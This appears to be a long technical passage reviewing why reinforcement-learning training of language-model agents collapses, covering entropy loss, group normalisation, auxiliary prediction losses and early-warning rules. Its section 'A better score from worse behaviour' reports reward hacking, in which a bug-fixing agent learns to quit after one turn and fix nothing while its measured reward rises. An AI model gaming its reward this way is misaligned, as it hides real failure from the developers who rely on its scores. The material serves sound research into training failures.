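On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved and then collapsed. At the start, the Bandit agent gave varied reasons for its choice, such as the patience of dragons or the speed of phoenixes. By step 150, its replies were near copies of one sentence saying it would pick Dragon, without a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. In their account, training strengthens a stock phrase that happened to earn reward, and the model then learns from its own increasingly uniform output.

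In Bandit, Dragon is the better option, so an agent that always picks it is playing correctly. But the agent's reasoning shrank from 66 tokens per reply to 18 over 200 training steps, which could matter if the options changed. On a version of Bandit where the names suggested the wrong option, a model trained to reason chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for one trained without reasoning. On Sokoban, reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90, but it had hardly helped, since models scored 21.5 per cent with it and 20.7 per cent without it. Repetitive reasoning is therefore a weak sign of failure unless the reward falls too.

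Wang and colleagues looked for early signs of collapse. One is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, the spread and the reward fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. On Bandit, the spread was lowest around step 70, well before the reward peaked at step 120. That low point may have been harmless. The agents tended to prefer the safe option, Phoenix, before moving to the risky one, and Phoenix gives the same reward every time, so an agent that always picks it has no spread.

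Erratic or rapidly rising entropy was another sign. Later, the size of the updates jumped, at step 90 on Frozen Lake, 110 on Sokoban and 170 on Bandit. After these jumps, the agents were unlikely to recover.

PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban and reached higher scores first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's second network, which gives smoother estimates of the expected reward. On Frozen Lake the order was reversed, probably because the slippery ice makes those estimates unreliable. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop, where the model started with useful knowledge. Since PPO does not compare attempts within a group, group normalisation cannot be the only cause of these collapses, though it may have contributed under GRPO. When no attempt at a Sokoban puzzle succeeds, the returns still differ because of the penalties for actions taken, and GRPO can amplify that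 difference as it amplified Yu Wang's bonus.

A stabilised version, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting positions where rewards vary most, by default the top quarter. It also drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. In the PPO runs on Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75 per cent of the data delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the whole run.

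Stable training did not make the agents good at the games. Models trained with StarPO-S solved 20.3 per cent of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8 per cent of Frozen Lake games. The same kind of model, trained to imitate solutions found by a search program, solved 74.6 per cent and 23 per cent respectively. The small model could evidently learn Sokoban, but reinforcement learning did not bring it to that level.

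### How correct rewards reduce variety

A perfectly accurate reward also narrows what a model does. Suppose a model can take three routes to an answer. Routes A and B always succeed and route C always fails, and the model picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 for A and B and −0.8 for C. In the simplified policy described earlier, each push is the probability times the advantage:

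| Route | Probability | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

Route A becomes more likely than route B, although both are equally good. Rarer routes are at a greater disadvantage. In groups of eight attempts, a route with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, so training almost never tests it.

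Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a general rule for such a policy. In one update, the change in entropy is approximately

−η × Cov(log π(*a* | *s*), π(*a* | *s*) × *A*)

where η is the size of the update and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the likelier choices also tend to have the higher values of π × *A*. Entropy falls when training rewards what the model already prefers, and rises when it rewards something rare. If the only successful choice of two starts at a probability of 0.2, entropy first rises from 0.50 to 0.69 as that choice reaches 0.5, then falls to 0.06 by the time it reaches 0.99.

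In practice the fall dominates. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 per cent of the loss in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. They found that one curve described each run:

*R* = −*a* e^*H* + *b*

Here *R* is accuracy on test problems, *H* is policy entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the model and the data. With the made-up values *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, accuracy is 40 per cent at an entropy of 0.69, where e^*H* is 2. Reducing entropy to 0.10 raises accuracy to about 49 per cent. Reducing it to zero adds only about one more percentage point, bringing accuracy to its ceiling of *b* − *a*, or 50 per cent.

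The curve, fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, forecast accuracy on mathematics over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points. But two quantities that level off at the same time will often fit a simple curve, whether or not one limits the other. An experiment by Cui and colleagues is better evidence that lost variety holds models back. When they restrained the few tokens that reduce entropy most, the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent. They caution that patterns have differed in studies with other models or other sources of training data.

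In the later paper *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) dispute the use of entropy as a gauge. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with six methods each, running each combination of method and model only once. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the models solved 61 and 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems. Across the methods, accuracy did not follow entropy. The fitted curve therefore cannot rank methods that change entropy deliberately, but this result does not refute it as a description of a single run without entropy control.

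Yu and colleagues point out that average entropy mixes successful attempts with failed ones. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 in successful attempts and 0.6 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.28, although neither kind of attempt has become less varied. In their measurements, failed attempts did generally have higher entropy. But the number of distinct strategies in correct solutions also fell to some extent in every trained model where they could measure it. The fall in entropy therefore reflects a real loss of alternatives as well as fewer mistakes.

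The training algorithm also contributes to collapse. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many policy gradient methods inherently reduce entropy, and that numerical precision affects it too. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with the same correct rewards, removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

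Repetition can also accompany rising entropy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes agents whose failed attempts closely resemble their successful ones. Penalising the failures then makes the successes less likely too, and the model spreads its probability over poorer options. During these surges in entropy, the agents repeated more sentences within a reply and hallucinated more, so a developer watching only for falling entropy would have missed the problem.

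### When every attempt scores alike

In Yu Wang's runs, the prediction bonus became the main training signal in groups where every attempt earned the same task reward. Without that bonus, these groups leave only secondary terms, such as the KL penalty or an entropy bonus. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that GRPO's objective then reduces to the KL penalty. In its experiments with agents that operate phone screens, such groups were common throughout training and tended to become more common. The agents became consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others.

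Long tasks make this much worse. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a task that requires *H* correct moves, each made with probability ε, so an attempt succeeds with probability ε^*H*. If ε is one half and each group has eight attempts, the first success takes about 128 groups on average for a ten-move task and about 131,000 for a twenty-move task.

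*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a model that earned a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, so every attempt in a group received the same reward. The run was stuck from the start, even though no degenerate behaviour had been rewarded.

Unanimous groups do not always mean that a run is failing. Verma nearly stopped another run, on hard competition mathematics, because 70 per cent of its steps showed no reward and no loss, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. Groups can also be unanimous because the model is succeeding. A model that solves a problem 95 per cent of the time will get all eight attempts right in about two groups out of three. Verma therefore recommends counting the all-right and all-wrong groups separately.

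In a more puzzling case, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software bugs, earning 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. According to Verma, the model almost never succeeded, so it settled on a short, safe answer. But short failures earned the same zero as long ones. The run also had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so groups in which every attempt failed produced no gradient. The rare groups with a success probably drove the change, perhaps helped by the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. Neither possibility explains why the outputs became so short.

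One of Yu and colleagues' runs more closely resembles the collapse of the household agents. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for a correct final answer in a box. Its accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The replies had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a boxed answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Replies cut off before the box earned nothing, so nearly every attempt failed and the model received almost no training signal to shorten its replies.

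Training was stuck in the same sense as in Yu Wang's experiment, even though this run had no reward for prediction. The run used Clip-Cov, a method that Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy. Clip-Cov does not always lead to collapse, since at 3 billion parameters it gave the best average accuracy of the six methods. It is not known why the replies first grew longer.

### A better score from worse behaviour

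Behaviour can deteriorate while the measured performance improves. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, built a system in which one language model plans and diagnoses the training of others. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to fix bugs in code repositories. Between steps 75 and 125, its score on unseen bugs rose from 29.71 to 33.28 per cent, while the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. A filter for degenerate attempts had caught 23 at the start of training and caught 194 at step 125. It looked for three patterns:

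- abandonment: the agent stops within three turns without editing any code
- idling: the agent edits nothing and earns no reward for correctness
- endless repetition, which Chen and colleagues also call the Echo Trap: the agent continues for more than 60 turns and earns no reward for correctness

The last test measures length and failure rather than repetition, so it also counts an agent that works hard on a difficult bug and fails. Longer attempts may have helped the agent fix more bugs. Chen and colleagues rejected this version of the model, so nobody knows whether its score would later have fallen. The training reward dropped from 0.59 to 0.45 as the score rose, which was a warning sign. That reward included terms besides fixing the bug, so the case does not show what would have happened with a pure task reward.

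Their attempt to shorten the episodes had a much worse result. They multiplied the correctness reward by

1 − 0.3 × (turns used / maximum turns)

and compared this with a run that lacked the multiplier. Both runs gave partial credit for correctness.

| Training step | With multiplier: bugs fixed (per cent) | Correctness reward | Turns | Without it: bugs fixed (per cent) | Correctness reward | Turns |
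|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 | 0.834 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 0.821 | 36.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 0.892 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 0.862 | 44.3 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.911 | 1.2 | 29.5 | 0.860 | 44.2 |

By step 175, the agent with the multiplier stopped after a single turn and fixed nothing, and 97 per cent of its groups were unanimous. Its correctness reward was still 0.910, higher than that of the agent that was fixing bugs. Presumably most of the tests that earned partial credit already passed on the unmodified code, so doing nothing earned almost the full reward. The multiplier made this the most rewarded behaviour available. Unlike the household agents, this one increased its reward while its real performance fell, which is reward hacking in the formal sense.

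Agents can also fill an episode with turns that contain nothing usable. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, and defines a "void turn" as one that contains neither code nor a final answer. It traces the problem to tool output, which looks unlike the text the model has learned from. After reading this output, the model starts generating improbable tokens, which can produce very large updates that destabilise training. On this account, void turns result from instability and bring the agent no reward.

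### Loops with other causes

An agent may be stuck because the environment offers no way to succeed. In Sokoban, the player can push a box but cannot pull it, so a box pushed into a corner away from its target stays there. The player can still walk around, but the box remains in the corner whatever the policy, so these positions form an absorbing set in the environment. Pacing up and down is then no worse than anything else the agent could do, apart from the penalty for each action. The mistake was the push, and it points to a problem with training only if training made such pushes more common or failed to make them rarer. The next episode starts with a new puzzle, so the stuck box does not prevent further learning.

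Counting actions cannot distinguish this case from the household agents' case, so the experimenter has to check whether the task was still solvable when the agent began to repeat itself. In ALFWorld, the game still accepted other commands, so the repetition there came from the policy.

Many models also loop before experimenters start training them with rewards. At step 0 of Chen and colleagues' run, 7.8 per cent of attempts already lasted more than 70 turns. The Qwen2.5 model that Che and colleagues tested on ALFWorld spent about a quarter of its steps in loops before training. Both models may have had reinforcement learning from their developers, so these results don't prove that loops arise without it. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues saw repeating failed commands in 2020 is better evidence, because it had learned by imitation.

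We therefore cannot infer much about the optimiser from loops at the end of training without also counting loops at the start. Yu Wang's comparison runs provide a similar check, since the healthy model repeated itself far less often than the collapsed one. The optimiser caused that difference. If the model looped from the start and training did not change that, the more likely cause is a reward that never distinguished looping from other failures.

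## Preventing collapse, and failing to reverse it

Mean-only normalisation prevented collapse in Wang's household agents when training used it from the first step. Wang later tried it on an agent that had already collapsed, and it did not recover. No other agent that collapsed under the prediction bonus recovered either, so a developer who uses such a bonus has to prevent collapse.

### Three failed rescues

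The simplest way to try to reverse collapse is to keep training. After the 1.7-billion-parameter model first scored zero on a test, it trained for 120 more steps, which gave it 3,840 more attempts at chores, but its score stayed at zero.

In a second test, Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a bonus coefficient that fell smoothly from 0.1 to zero at step 150. Success began to decline at about step 57, when the coefficient was still 0.068, and reached zero by about step 85. Wang treats the last 30 steps, when the coefficient was below 0.01, as effectively plain GRPO. That overstates the change, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a coefficient of 0.001 as easily as one of 0.1. If the agent's predictions had still varied, the bonus could have kept most of its effect almost until the end.

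The third test avoids this problem. Wang resumed a collapsed 4-billion-parameter run from step 125, which was 70 steps after its first test without a success, and trained it for 50 more steps with mean-only normalisation. The largest advantages, which had been between 5 and 9, fell to about 0.1, so the amplification had stopped. The agent still finished no chores in any of the eleven tests during those 50 steps.

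Policy entropy rose with the shrinking bonus, as it had with the constant one. The more varied wording did not help, because the agent could only finish a chore by issuing a different command.

All these changes weakened or removed a pressure towards predictable behaviour, but none of them led the agent to finish a chore, so it had no success to learn from. At the start of training, the agent still succeeds occasionally, and mean-only normalisation lets the reward for those successes outweigh the bonus.

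Wang did not try more direct remedies, such as training the collapsed agent to imitate successful episodes or giving it much easier chores. A developer who saved a copy of the model before the decline can also go back to it.

### What a finite run can establish

No finite run can show that training would never have recovered. The agent had no successes in eleven tests of 32 games each, or 352 games in total. An agent that still finished its chore in one game out of 120 would fail all 352 about one time in twenty. The tests therefore rule out success rates much above 1 per cent, but not smaller ones.

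A very small success rate would not have helped in runs this short. With 32 attempts per training step, an agent that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would succeed about once every 310 steps, which is more than twice the length of a run.

One of Wang's 8-billion-parameter runs learned its predictions by imitation, with no prediction reward. It scored zero in three tests in a row, from step 20 to step 30, then recovered without intervention and finished 85.0 per cent of games in the longer test. Three tests are only 96 games, and an agent with a 3 per cent success rate would fail all of them about one time in twenty. Another run with the same settings but a different random seed scored zero in 27 tests in a row and never recovered. At step 30, an experimenter could not have told from the test scores alone which run would recover.

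Applied to training, "absorbing" means that the agent did not leave the state within the steps and under the changes that Wang tried. A much longer run might end differently, because once the advantages are close to zero, the KL penalty is one of the few influences left, and it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. The comparison runs learned the chores from that same model.

### Four ways to prevent it

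All four preventive measures below stopped the 4-billion-parameter model from collapsing, but they did not leave it equally capable.

| Measure | Success in the last six tests (per cent) | Success in 140 games (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, three runs | 49.5, 39.1, 51.6 | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| Mean-only normalisation from the start | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Dropping all-fail groups | 39.6 | 40.7 |
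| Withdrawing the bonus early | 40.1 | Not tested |
| Normalising each reward separately, two runs | 31.2, 42.2 | 27.9, 32.1 |

Wang withdrew the bonus early, using the same smooth curve as in the failed rescue but ending it during the early gains. The agent still had successes to learn from when the bonus disappeared. Its final score was within the range of the runs that never had a bonus, so the early gains left no lasting advantage.

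Withdrawing the bonus early also requires knowing when the decline will begin, and the timing of the collapse varied by tens of steps with the model, the random seed and the group size. A developer would have to withdraw the bonus before the earliest likely collapse, which would leave it little time to help.

Dropping all-fail groups resembles a step in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that shares its name with the mathematics problem set mentioned earlier. Bay and Yearick describe that step as skipping every group whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. With a prediction bonus, this filter would miss the all-fail groups because the bonus gives them a standard deviation above zero, so the filter has to use the task reward alone.

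*GDPO* normalises each reward separately, which preserves differences that ordinary group normalisation can hide. Suppose a group contains two attempts, each able to earn two rewards of 1, and one of them earns nothing. Ordinary group normalisation gives the better attempt an advantage of +0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives it +0.71 for one and +1.41 for both. When *GDPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and the share of correctly formatted replies from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent.

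The same property is harmful for a prediction bonus. In the earlier example of four attempts at a chore, where only the fourth succeeded, ordinary normalisation left a gap of just 0.008 between the advantages of the best and worst predictors among the three failures. Normalising the prediction scores separately, with a weight of 0.1, raises that gap to about 0.13. Separate normalisation therefore limits the bonus in all-fail groups but strengthens it in groups with a success. This may be why Wang's agents did not collapse but still learned less. Verma also had poor results with the method, and one of the book's chapters is titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

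*GDPO* tests another remedy: giving the easier reward only when the model also earns the harder one. Its mathematics experiments used one reward for correct answers and another for answers within a length limit. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although more answers then exceeded the limit.

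With the household agents, this rule would reward good predictions only in successful episodes. All-fail groups would then contain no bonus to amplify, which should protect against collapse in much the same way as dropping those groups. But designers add a dense reward so that the agent can learn something when every attempt fails, and both remedies remove that reward from all-fail groups. Mean-only normalisation keeps the bonus at its intended size, but at that size it brought no measurable benefit.

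### When the division helps

Removing the division is the most successful of the four measures, but *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the division as an automatic step size. Training follows the slope of the expected reward, and where that slope changes quickly, a large step can overshoot. The paper proves, for a simplified policy, that the slope's rate of change is at most proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering the question correctly. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong therefore allow larger steps.

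Dividing by the standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), multiplies the update by 2 when *p* is 0.5 and by about 4.6 when *p* is 0.05. The paper proves a better guarantee on the speed of learning if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another. The second assumption held approximately at the start of the paper's experiments and held less well as training went on.

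In the experiments on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, runs with and without the division were level for the first 100 training steps. By step 300, runs with the division were ahead by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the division made no clear difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise found little effect in 80-step runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 52.6 per cent with the usual method, and 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs that dropped both the division and a correction for answer length.

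These results concern rewards that measure only whether an answer is correct, so the spread of rewards within a group reflects how hard the question is for the model. When every attempt in a group fails but the reward includes a prediction bonus, dividing by this spread instead sets an efficient pace for learning to predict, which doesn't help a developer who wants the agent to finish chores.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The division is worth keeping when only task performance varies within groups and the tasks differ in difficulty. It is dangerous when attempts with the same task reward still differ in something the agent can control. The evidence is mixed for cases in between. Without any bonus, Wang's 4-billion-parameter model did better with mean-only normalisation, though only one run tested this. However, the tool-calling model in *GDPO* failed to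 learn the required format without the division.

### Teaching the predictions instead of rewarding them

Prediction can also enter training as an auxiliary loss, a second objective beside the reward. After each step, the program shows the model the form it should have filled in and trains it to write that text, just as initial training does with ordinary text. The combined loss, which training reduces, is

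loss = GRPO loss + β × average of −log *p*(target token)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct form, and β is a weight, 0.1 in most of Wang's runs.

This loss does not pass through the advantages, so the division cannot amplify it. It also does not reward the agent for choosing a predictable situation. It changes what the model writes about a situation once the agent is there, and affects the choice of action only indirectly, through shared parameters.

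The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5 per cent in the 140-game test with this loss and 44.1 per cent without it. Wang then replaced the correct forms with other text to test whether their content mattered.

| Target text | Success in 140 games (per cent) | Success in unseen games (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None, three runs | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 | 42.1, 37.1, 46.4 |
| Correct forms, three runs | 68.6, 57.9, 52.1 | 65.0, 45.0, 39.3 |
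| Correct forms shuffled between steps, two runs | 81.4, 67.9 | 73.6, 66.4 |
| Random words laid out as a form | 87.1 | 71.4 |
| Random words with no layout | 67.9 | 57.9 |
| None, but two passes over each batch | 48.6 | 39.3 |

Shuffled forms and random words did at least as well as correct predictions. The extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because two passes over each batch added little. Random disturbance doesn't explain it either, because when Wang replaced the imitation updates with noise of the same size, the model scored 43.2 per cent in its last six tests, within the range of the runs without an auxiliary loss.

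Wang concludes that practice in writing any fixed text steadies the model. The size of the effect is uncertain. A third run with shuffled forms averaged only 48.9 per cent in its last six tests, no better than training without them. Mean-only normalisation, which omits the division, reached 57.9 per cent with no auxiliary loss, so the imitation may partly be making up for harm done by the division. No run combined mean-only normalisation with the auxiliary loss.

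The gain was also unreliable elsewhere. On WebShop's small catalogue, two runs with correct forms scored 63.0 and 46.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 without the loss and 67.0 with shuffled forms. On the game with hidden rules, correct forms scored 17.1 per cent, shuffled forms 15.0 and plain GRPO 10.7, differences that could all be due to chance.

### Does it matter what the agent predicts?

Other researchers credit similar gains to learning how the environment works. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained command-line agents to predict the terminal's output. On a public benchmark of 89 tasks, with five attempts at each, the success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 2.70 to 5.17 per cent (12 to 23 successes), and that of a model with 14 billion rose from 5.17 to 10.79 per cent (23 to 48). On 100 tasks like those used in training, the smaller model improved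 from 54.9 to 63.7 per cent.

The trained models also became much better at predicting the results of another model's commands, whereas plain GRPO hardly changed this ability. This shows that the models learned to predict, but it does not show that the learning caused their success. The main experiments did not include a run with shuffled output, the control that undermined the same explanation in Wang's case.

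Shrivastava and colleagues' best evidence that prediction itself helps comes from switching off the task reward and training an already capable agent for up to 100 more steps only to predict terminal output. At best, its success rate rose by 3.8 points on tasks like its earlier ones, by 10.0 on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on a third set, but it fell by 3.9 on a fourth. For the last three sets they kept only attempts with well-formed commands, because on hard tasks the agent otherwise learned to predict its own errors and loops.

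Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* and got the opposite result.

| Target text | ALFWorld (per cent) | WebShop (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| True next observation | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| Observations shuffled between actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

These are averages over three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain disappeared when the observations no longer matched the actions, so the content did matter here.

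Part of the disagreement may come from the loss. Lu and colleagues use 1 − *p* for each token instead of the usual −log *p*, and ignore tokens that already have a probability above 0.2. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the gradient on its logit is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under the usual loss. Random tokens are mostly improbable, so this control hardly trained the model on them and cannot test Wang's claim that training on arbitrary text helps. The shuffled observations are a fairer test, because much of their wording is still likely.

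When Lu and colleagues switched to the usual loss with true observations, ALFWorld success fell to 68.5 per cent, slightly below training without any auxiliary loss. They attribute this to unpredictable details such as product names, which the usual loss forces the model to learn. Wang's short forms contain no such details. Wang's comparison runs, which used a quarter of the usual training budget, also had more room to improve, and a generic steadying effect may help a model more while it is still learning slowly.

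Che and colleagues' earlier results tend to support Wang's view, since their model kept about nine tenths of its gain when it learned to predict unrelated observations. *Model What Matters* (2026) takes the opposite view and trains only on the parts of each observation useful for later decisions. A shuffled control under the usual loss and a full training budget would help settle the question.

A prediction reward has also succeeded on ALFWorld, in a 2026 method called RWML (reinforcement world model learning). According to Wang, the reward depends on how close the predicted observation is in meaning to the real one. It is based on accuracy itself, not on the change in accuracy since the previous step. *Model What Matters* adds that RWML trains the model to predict first and applies the task reward afterwards. This resembles withdrawing the prediction reward early, because the agent is no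 longer rewarded for predictability while it learns the task. RWML's developers warn that training a model to predict the next state token by token can make it collapse.

### Collapse without a prediction reward

An auxiliary loss can itself cause a collapse. At the 8-billion-parameter scale, Wang trained three runs on correct forms at the full weight of 0.1. One was the run that recovered from three zeros and reached 85.0 per cent. Another fell to zero by step 20 and stayed there. The third finished 71.9 per cent of its test games at step 40, then dropped to zero at about step 85.

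In the run that collapsed first, policy entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and the average reply shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Every attempt in every group failed, so the task reward contributed nothing while the imitation continued. This run had no prediction reward to amplify, so the explanation for the household agents' collapse does not apply to it.

All the milder versions stayed healthy:

- Shuffled forms at full weight reached 79.3 per cent in the 140-game test.
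- Correct forms at half weight averaged 65.1 per cent in the last six tests, with the same random seed as the first run to collapse.
- Asking for the form without training on it gave 52.1 per cent in the 140-game test, against 45.0 for the ordinary comparison run.

These results suggest that collapse is more likely when the auxiliary loss uses correct forms at full weight, but there are too few runs to establish this. Even if every run with an auxiliary loss had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, whatever its text or weight, the shuffled run and the half-weight run would both avoid collapse one time in nine. Wang also has no tested explanation for why correct text would be more dangerous than shuffled text.

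Shrivastava and colleagues independently found that the weight matters. They tried seven values between 0.001 and 0.2, and 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. At 0.1, performance levelled off or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict and useless for the task. This is close to a dark room, even though the runs had no reward for predictability. The two experiments scale their losses differently, so the same weight may not have the same effect in both.

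An auxiliary loss can also get training started when it otherwise would not. Lu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, where plain GRPO rarely found a success and finished at 4.0 per cent. With the auxiliary loss, the model began to succeed after several training steps and reached 62.2 per cent. Their method weights the loss most heavily in all-fail groups, which is where Wang's 8-billion-parameter run was stuck. It also limits the influence of any single token, which may be why the loss did no harm there. Nobody has yet tried it on an agent that has already collapsed.

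### Warning signs

Because prevention has to come early, Wang also looked for signs that a collapse is on its way. The resulting rule raises an alarm once a run has shown all of the following, not necessarily at the same time:

- Policy entropy has fallen.
- At least 95 per cent of predictions are correct.
- Episodes last at least 95 per cent of the step limit, or 47.5 of 50 steps in ALFWorld.

Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to fourteen others. Three of these had collapsed under the prediction reward, and the rule would have flagged them 73, 53 and 13 steps before they collapsed. Wang dates a collapse from the first test in a lasting stretch of tests with success rates of 6.5 per cent or less.

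The eleven runs that did not collapse produced one alarm, for the agent rewarded for reporting confidence. It is unclear whether that reward did some harm, so this may not have been a false alarm.

The rule detected all three collapses in the test, but that is a small sample. A rule that caught only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. Wang had also used two of the eleven healthy runs to design the rule, and at least five collapses that finished later, including both on WebShop, were not in the test.

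The rule needs all three signs because entropy also falls in runs that are going well. With mean-only normalisation, it dropped to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding. In one 4-billion-parameter run with the auxiliary loss, it reached 0.04 shortly before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. The collapsed 8-billion-parameter run had an entropy of 0.03, so a developer could not have told the improving run from the collapsed one from entropy alone. Under the prediction reward, entropy rises again after a collapse, so a check made late enough would miss the collapse.

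The rule also misses the collapses caused by the auxiliary loss. Episodes in those runs did not reach the step limit, so the third sign never appeared. The shrinking replies, together with the share of all-fail groups, would have been a better clue.

An alarm helps only if it leaves time to act. In the original 4-billion-parameter run, the decline began about 40 steps before the first test without a success. If that gap is typical, a warning 13 steps ahead comes after the decline has begun, and Wang's early withdrawal of the bonus worked because it came before. Wang did not test whether removing the bonus when the alarm went off would save a run.
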